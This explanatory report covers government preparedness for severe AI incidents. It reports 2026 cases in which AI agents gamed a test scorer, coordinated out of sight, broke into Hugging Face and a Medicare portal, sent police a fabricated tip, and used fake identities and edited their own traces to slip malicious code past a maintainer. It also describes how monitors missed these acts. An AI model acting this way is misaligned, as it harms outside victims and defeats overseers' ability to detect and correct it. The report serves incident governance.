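# National AI incident response and a global contingency plan for severe AI incidents

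## What a severe AI incident is and what governments must do about one

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. Many incidents concern only the company that runs the system and the people harmed. An incident is severe when the actual or likely harm is large enough, or spreads fast enough, to need a government response. Few governments have worked out how they would learn of a severe incident in time, or what they could do about it.

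The proposal for national authorities and shared contingency plans goes back to a September 2024 meeting in Venice, where computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for emergency preparedness. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they wanted an international agreement committing each country's AI safety authority to incident reporting, contingency plans, model registration and tripwires.

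### The terms

The definition of an AI incident given above follows *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls potential dangers "hazards". *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, involving an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision. While assigned to fix a routine bug, the agent deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, and the service went down for 13 hours.

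A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. One of the ten cases examined in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for AI agents with an exposed database, where the harm was modest but an attacker could have made it severe. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the public AI Incident Database accepts them, while the definitions used by the OECD and the EU's AI Act mainly cover harm that has already happened. An authority using the narrower definition may learn of a dangerous fault only after it has harmed someone.

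The newer term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. (The full term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which has been the US government's name for AI since September 2026, whether or not the AI's abilities exceed human ones.) A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks limits its operator set or implied, even if nobody outside the company is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from the developer Anthropic. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website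 and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them.

Loss of control is much graver. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This definition is close to the one in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition: the system must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The visa applications fall well short of both definitions, since Anthropic could still stop the model. A clear example would be a model that copies itself onto other computers and resists every attempt to shut it down, but such a case remains hypothetical. Experts disagree widely about how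 likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, though not at the level required, and Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that nobody had confirmed a real case. Both assessments predate the control incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October.

An incident of any kind becomes severe through its scale or speed. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of one episode, according to a count that Gomez and colleagues cite. Laws use narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California. These terms do not match, so a company may have to report an event in one place but not in another.

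### Control incidents and cyberattacks

A severe AI incident only partly resembles a cyber emergency, but most governments would be inclined to treat it as one because they already have plans and staff for those. A cyberattack threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information on it, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the threat. Nobody hacked the model that filed the visa applications, and the State Department said its own systems were never compromised.

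Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without instructions to do so, the developer has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But NIST, NSA and CISA also list control incidents that involve no intrusion, such as an agent that moves physical machinery without authority or carries out financial transactions nobody approved. When an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (a "prompt injection"), the agent's actions count as instructed under the guidance, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. A person asking a chatbot for help with a weapon is not a control incident either. Both can still be AI incidents under the OECD definition if harm follows, because it covers the use of a system as well as its failure, so a national plan that dealt only with control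 incidents would miss them.

The distinction affects who reports an incident. Ordinary security reporting, as described in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), assumes that a malicious attacker has damaged a system and that the victim operates it. That victim has the evidence, a reason to ask for help and usually something to patch. In a control incident, the operator of the AI system that caused the harm may have lost nothing, and the people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved.

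In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler point out that Australia's cyber arrangements, which include a designated minister, a coordinating department and a response plan, are all built around breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon breaches none of these. If officials handle the event as a cyber incident anyway, Grundy and Sadler argue, they will be unsure who leads and will call in the wrong people. This seems right about leadership but less so about methods. The US guidance builds openly on existing cybersecurity practice (restricted access, monitoring, drills), and a government can reuse much of its cyber plan for AI.

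### The chain of tasks

Under any response plan, somebody has to detect the incident, report it, assess its severity, contain it, investigate it, recover from it and learn from it. At nearly every step, someone other than the government has the necessary information or controls the AI system.

Detection begins with the developer, which runs automatic monitors over what its models receive and produce. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers, and the firms that sell access to models see other traces, but Bollinger and colleagues note that these companies are not the ones now watching for AI safety risks. Victims see the effects. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs. They also cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, so it is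 only a rough guide to how often monitors would miss a misbehaving agent. A clearer example comes from Philadelphia, where another Anthropic model under test sent the city's police a false tip in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police had the tip for about two months, apparently without knowing where it came from, before the developer noticed what its model had done. A government cannot see either set of records unless a law or an agreement gives it access.

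Reporting then depends on whoever noticed the incident, usually the developer, who has reason to avoid candour. Hoefer notes that a report on what failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Few governments have required developers to report anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that includes Britain, Australia and Israel, has 105 records on serious incident reporting. The researchers found a provision that requires or recommends some kind of report in 27 of them, and confirmed that there was none in the other 78. Even where reporting is required, there may be no plan for what to do next. The Future Society, a policy organisation, observes that California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but no US federal plan governs what happens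 when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Assessing severity requires combining information from different sources. A developer may know that its model has helped with a weapon or been stolen but never see the resulting harm, while police, hospitals and network operators may see the harm without knowing the cause. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue that an event should be escalated before anyone has confirmed damage if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and its result. Their own test also shows how hard it is to score harm. On their five-level scale, a single Grok image rates a 2 or 3 and all the images together rate a 4 or 5. Yet when they scored the episode one category of harm at a time, it never rated above 3, because distress and loss of dignity matched none of the written descriptions.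 Severity is even harder to judge for loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an emergency response should start.

The government's lack of direct power is clearest in containment. A developer can restrict access to a model, return to an earlier version or terminate a running agent, and a cloud provider can cut off its computing power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a scale of further measures in case these fail. Class 0 covers closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. Class 1 covers shutting down networks and denying computing power. Class 2 covers shutting down electricity and production, which would do catastrophic harm, to prevent something worse. For accidents, such as many agents interacting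 faster than people can follow, the paper recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. The response to a system that actively tries to evade control has to escalate step by step, because the system may adapt.

No real incident has reached the upper severity classes. Authority matters in these classes because a company cannot order a national network shutdown, and a government may not be able to either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

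Investigators need the agent's logs, the instructions and permissions it had at the time, and the developer's internal record of the safeguards it chose. Companies hold all of this evidence. The US guidance that they collect and keep it is voluntary, and a government without a right to the records has to rely on the company's account of its own failure. Even with better access, existing memory systems may not let anyone trace what happened when many agents work together, Sidhu and colleagues note, and keeping fuller logs means keeping more of users' private data.

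During recovery, victims restore their own systems, and the developer decides when the agent may run again. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to verify and strengthen containment before restarting it. In the worst case, the incident can start again if people lift the restrictions while the cause remains, and Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system might have left dormant copies behind. A health ministry that had to tell hospitals whether to reconnect a service would depend on the developer's evidence that the fault was gone.

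Learning from incidents is the one task for which a government has a natural advantage, because it could compare failures that rival companies do not show each other. Aviation has long worked this way, under international rules that require no-blame investigations of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI. They also found that basic questions of counting remain open, such as whether the same fault recurring across a thousand deployments of one model is one incident or a thousand.

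### Why one country's plan may not be enough

Suppose a developer in one country runs its model in a data centre in a second, and an agent disables a hospital's systems in a third. The third country's government has the patients and the evidence of harm, but may have no authority over the developer or the data centre. The first country's government could perhaps demand the logs, if it knew that anything had happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a count in which 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so most other governments would be dealing with a foreign company. Jurisdiction is an even greater obstacle to containment. Gruetzemacher writes that stopping a system that has spread across borders will take either coordination or the unilateral violation of other countries' sovereignty.

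An incident is harder to contain when copies of the model are outside the developer's control. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can switch the model off, but once they are published or stolen, nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible, and notes that users can remove a released model's safeguards fairly easily. Bollinger and colleagues are less worried about theft than they might once have been, because the strongest performance increasingly depends on heavy computation while a model is in use, and a small number of cloud providers supply most of that computation. If they are right, governments could still intervene through those providers, though the providers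 may be in another country's jurisdiction. This would help little against a model running on private machines, where outsiders can see least.

International plans have drawbacks, such as slow negotiations and limits on national freedom of action, and many incidents do not need them. Gomez and colleagues propose that governments involve other countries mainly when containment requires their help, and otherwise send an alert or do nothing. Even the arrangements for this limited cooperation are mostly missing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for notifying one another of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

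## Four incidents of 2026 and when governments learned of them

In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic, two American frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), acted against outside organisations without instructions. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month an Anthropic model attacked an open-source software project while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it. In October Anthropic disclosed incidents involving visa applications and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. None of these events needed a national emergency response, but the dates show how soon a government could expect to learn of a more serious incident.

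| Incident | When it happened | When the operator noticed | When a government knew | When the public knew | Delay before a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Up to 5 days |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | 18 June | By September | September | By November | 75–104 days |
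| Anthropic model files visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October | 9 October | 123–161 days |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | 75–83 days |
| Anthropic model attacks software project in UK test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | By 6 August | 3 days |

The last column gives the time from the first known act to the day a public body knew that an AI agent was responsible. It gives a range where an event is dated only to the month or to "early October", which here means 1 to 9 October.

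### July: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. They lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

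*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two of its writers are researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third is at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

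The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and officials looking for a hostile actor behind the attack would not have found one. Many of the agents had mistakenly received tasks with no legitimate solution, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the work, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and the research model for most of the rest, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

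OpenAI had warnings well before July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that when evaluations resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

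They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about 17,600 actions, according to the company's own reconstruction, as reported in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 16 July, the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system and detected largely with Hugging Face's own AI tools. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

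OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, after agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes those attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they called Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

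OpenAI took eight days from the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems to notice anything, nine to connect its agents with the attack and ten to tell the public. It made the connection 23 days after the alert of 27 June. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

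A government body first heard of the attack from the victim. OpenAI's chronology of key technical events has no entry for informing a government, though a technical chronology might well omit one. No independent party has checked when people at OpenAI knew what. Wijk and colleagues' agreement covered the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. Their counts of agents and messages are the best available, but the dates of OpenAI's response come from OpenAI and can be only partly checked against Hugging Face's disclosure.

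OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. After another research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI began a broader pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This would have shortened the response on 19 July if someone had given the order promptly. On 27 June, however, the on-call staff saw the activity and decided no halt order was necessary.

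California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's report is relevant to that allegation because the company admits in it that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Hoefer warned that such candour could be costly, and other developers may write more guarded reports after watching the case. A suit may make companies more careful, but it does not alert a government to an attack while there is still time to act.

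### June: the Australian Medicare portal

The breach in Australia happened earlier, but the government learned of it later. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the event to 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare statistics. Nobody was testing the agent's ability to hack, so tighter rules for cyber evaluations, the main lesson OpenAI drew from the Hugging Face incident, might not have prevented the breach.

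According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, between 75 and 104 days after it happened. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements seem fair, since a statistics portal is far less critical than a hospital network, but the government had no say in whether or when it would learn that a foreign company's agent had been inside one of its systems.

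How much of the delay was OpenAI's choice depends on when it noticed the breach. If its staff knew in June, they kept it from the Australian government for the whole Australian winter. OpenAI may equally have found the breach only after the Hugging Face incident, when it reviewed millions of past agent runs. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, which fits a search through old records better than prompt detection. A legal deadline for reporting would address deliberate delay but do little to help companies detect breaches sooner.

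By November, the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to the title of the Information Age article. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler had already proposed a crisis plan in Open Forum before the breach. Australia's National AI Plan, released the previous December, commits the country to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis management framework. That framework is organised by type of hazard, and Grundy and Sadler want AI incidents to have their own category and a dedicated plan.

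Australia's National Coordination Mechanism brings together the organisations needed in an emergency, but most AI developers, data-centre operators and AI safety experts have never dealt with it. Much of Grundy and Sadler's case is that these groups should make contact with it before a crisis. They also want officials to work out in advance who may authorise which measures, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a computing provider to intervene, and how each would affect essential services that depend on AI. The plan would include lines of communication with other countries, above all the United States, and the government would rehearse it through its national programme of exercises. Grundy and Sadler also propose reviewing critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covers providers of high-end AI computing and operators of essential AI services.

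The Medicare breach supports some of these arguments more than others. Grundy and Sadler's central complaint, that cyber arrangements do not fit AI incidents, hardly applies, because cyber plans cover unauthorised access to a government portal. Australian officials could easily have classified the breach once they knew about it. But they did not know, and by September no agent was still running that they could contain, so the proposed menu of emergency measures would also have come too late.

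A standing contact between OpenAI and the Australian government looks more useful, since it would have removed any doubt about whom to call. The proposed review of infrastructure law might help more if it led to a legal duty to share information, but a duty on operators in Australia might not reach an American company whose agent visits an Australian website. Grundy and Sadler's proposal is mostly a plan for responding to incidents, whereas the breach exposed a weakness in how the government learns of them. There is a good case for the plan, but it rests on incidents that Australia has not yet had, such as the misuse of a model for biological weapons.

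### October: Anthropic's visa applications and false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared on 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it rated the real-world impact as minimal.

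The visa applications were the oldest of the dated cases. A model filed one in May and another 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and Anthropic told US officials in early October after an internal review. The first application went unreported to them for at least 123 days. The August applications are more worrying because the failure had gone uncaught for three months and then recurred. If Anthropic had noticed the May application at the time, it could probably have prevented the others.

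The murder tip has the best-documented timeline. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. It was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a public site for information about unsolved killings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). In the part of the message reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the page contained no description.

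Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. This matters for reporting because the US definition of a control incident depends on whether an agent broke a limit that its operator had set or implied. No sensible operator wants invented evidence in a murder case, so a limit against it was surely implied. But a company that read its own instructions narrowly could conclude that the model had broken no rule and that there was nothing to report.

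The police department dated the tip to 18 July. It had treated the message as spam and never passed it to investigators. Anthropic detected the submission in late September, 65 to 74 days later if "late" means the last ten days of the month, and told the police in early October, at most about two and a half weeks after detecting it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the criticism in the press was about how long the company took to report the tip, although detecting it took much longer. A rule requiring developers to report within three days of discovery would have informed the police about two weeks sooner at best, while daily checks of what test models submit to live websites might have led to a report in July.

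Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Hoefer writes that the White House's new AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

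### July: the UK's own test

In the British case, AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was running the agents, so the government did not depend on a company to tell it about the incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

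AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

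Impossible tasks played a part here too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also could not say at first how far the agent was treating the situation as fiction. In October, its follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

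The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This was much faster than OpenAI's response nine days earlier, although AISI had far fewer agents to deal with. The public knew by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on the disclosure. Before publishing, AISI had told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved.

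Even so, the agent had been active for up to three days inside an organisation that exists to study dangerous AI behaviour. AISI acknowledges that it caught the activity after the fact through general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI also credits its own procedures with finding the behaviour, which is only partly right. The agent reacted to a public challenge to its code, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, so someone outside the institute must have objected before the alert or during that hour.

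### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, an AI company with its own security staff and AI tools for analysing intrusions, appears to be the only affected organisation that worked out by itself that an AI agent was attacking it. The maintainer of the open-source project recognised that the code was bad, which was enough to stop it. The Philadelphia police treated the tip as spam, which gave them no reason to contact an AI developer. The State Department had not yet processed the visa applications.

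OpenAI learned of its incident because its agents also attacked OpenAI. Anthropic found the visa applications and the tip by reviewing old transcripts, and AISI found its agent through a general-purpose network alarm. No monitor designed to catch an agent acting against outsiders raised the alarm at the time in any of these cases. AISI is now building such a monitor, and OpenAI says it is expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning.

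A public authority probably could not have noticed the Philadelphia incident without being told, because the only evidence was a short anonymous message on a public form. The State Department might have noticed something odd about 19 unfinished applications within one month, but nothing in them would necessarily have pointed to a model being tested at a company in San Francisco. The government was most likely to notice the Medicare portal incident on its own, because unauthorised access usually leaves traces and a government can monitor its own portals. But those traces would not necessarily have shown that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was. The one government body that did detect an agent promptly was monitoring its own computers.

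An authority might have done better by combining two reports. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its internal systems. By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an unidentified group of AI agents had attacked it, and it had told law enforcement. Anyone with both pieces of information on 16 July would have had an obvious reason to call OpenAI first, four days before OpenAI made the connection itself. OpenAI would have had to report an event that, as far as it knew, had harmed nobody else, so a rule limited to actual harm would not have been enough. Hugging Face's report would also have had to reach people who knew what to look for. Four days is a small gain when the attack is over, but it could matter a great deal if the agents were still at work somewhere else, as OpenAI's agents were in its own systems until 19 July.

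The dates in these cases also make the companies look somewhat better than they should, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found and disclosed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. A reporting law can shorten this kind of delay, where a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet.

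Anthropic's record before October shows that a company can miss serious incidents even when it is looking for them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January. Staff found its transcripts in August, at least six months after the event, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The false tip became known only after Anthropic had published that result. It does not contradict the result, because Anthropic rates the October cases as much less severe, though a police department might consider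 them more serious than Anthropic does.

Members of the US Congress have tried to get a fuller count. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent Anthropic questions about the breaches the company had disclosed in July, including when it had learned of each one and whether it had looked for them only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called the reply insufficient and listed questions it said were unanswered, including how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits and whether Anthropic had told any government body.

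## United States: voluntary federal reporting and binding state laws

A letter from a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer. When Casar's office wrote to Anthropic, no federal law specifically required frontier developers to report what their agents had done. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described a system in which companies decide how, when and what to report. The White House has asked for voluntary reports since October. California has required reports of the most serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The federal request covers most cases of serious misbehaviour by agents, but developers can decline it, and the binding state laws cover very few of those cases.

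### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, around the start of October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is meant to guard against excessive regulation.

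Its first case was Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications. The leaders responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. They warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No rule backed this demand. "Immediately" could mean an hour after an engineer sees a strange log entry or a week after lawyers agree on what happened, and nobody specified the consequences of being late. Companies still had some reason to heed the warning, because Ferguson's agency can sue them over unfair or deceptive practices.

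The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first formal meeting. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the 120-day period, so it ends on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Clayton said the meeting built on an accord that Trump and AI chief executives had signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it.

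Michael's task is to design the process by which AI companies report to the government. Stan writes that the process should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to drop its safeguards) and other problems. This broad list includes events in which the model did what a person told it to do. The demand for immediate disclosure came before the process existed, and Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with companies in mid-November.

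A reporting system also depends on who receives the reports. The government's main civilian centre for testing advanced models is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The arrangement is defensible, since in an emergency the White House would want to hear from its testers directly. But a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure voluntarily will consider who might see the report, and a foreign government will want to know whether the centre makes its technical judgements independently.

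### The ten key practices

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CAISSI wrote NIST's part. The guidance has ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness |
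| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The guidance covers both control incidents and near misses, and a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This includes the takeover of an internal OpenAI service that responders found on 5 July. The NSA's press release of 20 October is slightly less clear, because it describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the intent of the user. A company that relied on the press release could conclude that an agent acting out of control on the company's own servers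 does not count as a control incident. The guidance itself should take precedence, but the difference matters because companies decide for themselves whether to report.

The guidance for the preparation stage seems to reflect lessons from the summer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access they need, discard computing infrastructure after one use, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. Where possible, agents should reach only approved websites, through a monitored gateway. The agencies also advise developers to tell agents clearly where their task ends, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit any weakness in a system's configuration. Developers should also watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

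Under Practice 2, companies should set criteria for recognising incidents and near misses, score their severity, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has done something to them. The channel may be the most useful of these, because without it a victim who suspects an AI system has to guess which company and department to call. The agencies ask each company to have a severity scoring system, but they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one developer could rate an incident "moderate" that another would rate "critical", and an official comparing their reports would learn little from the labels.

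The detection stage covers the monitors and their security, since a monitor is worthless if an agent can switch it off or mislead it. In the response stage, developers preserve evidence and stop the activity. According to Hoefer, this involves reconstructing what the agents did, keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. Developers then strengthen their controls before letting agents resume.

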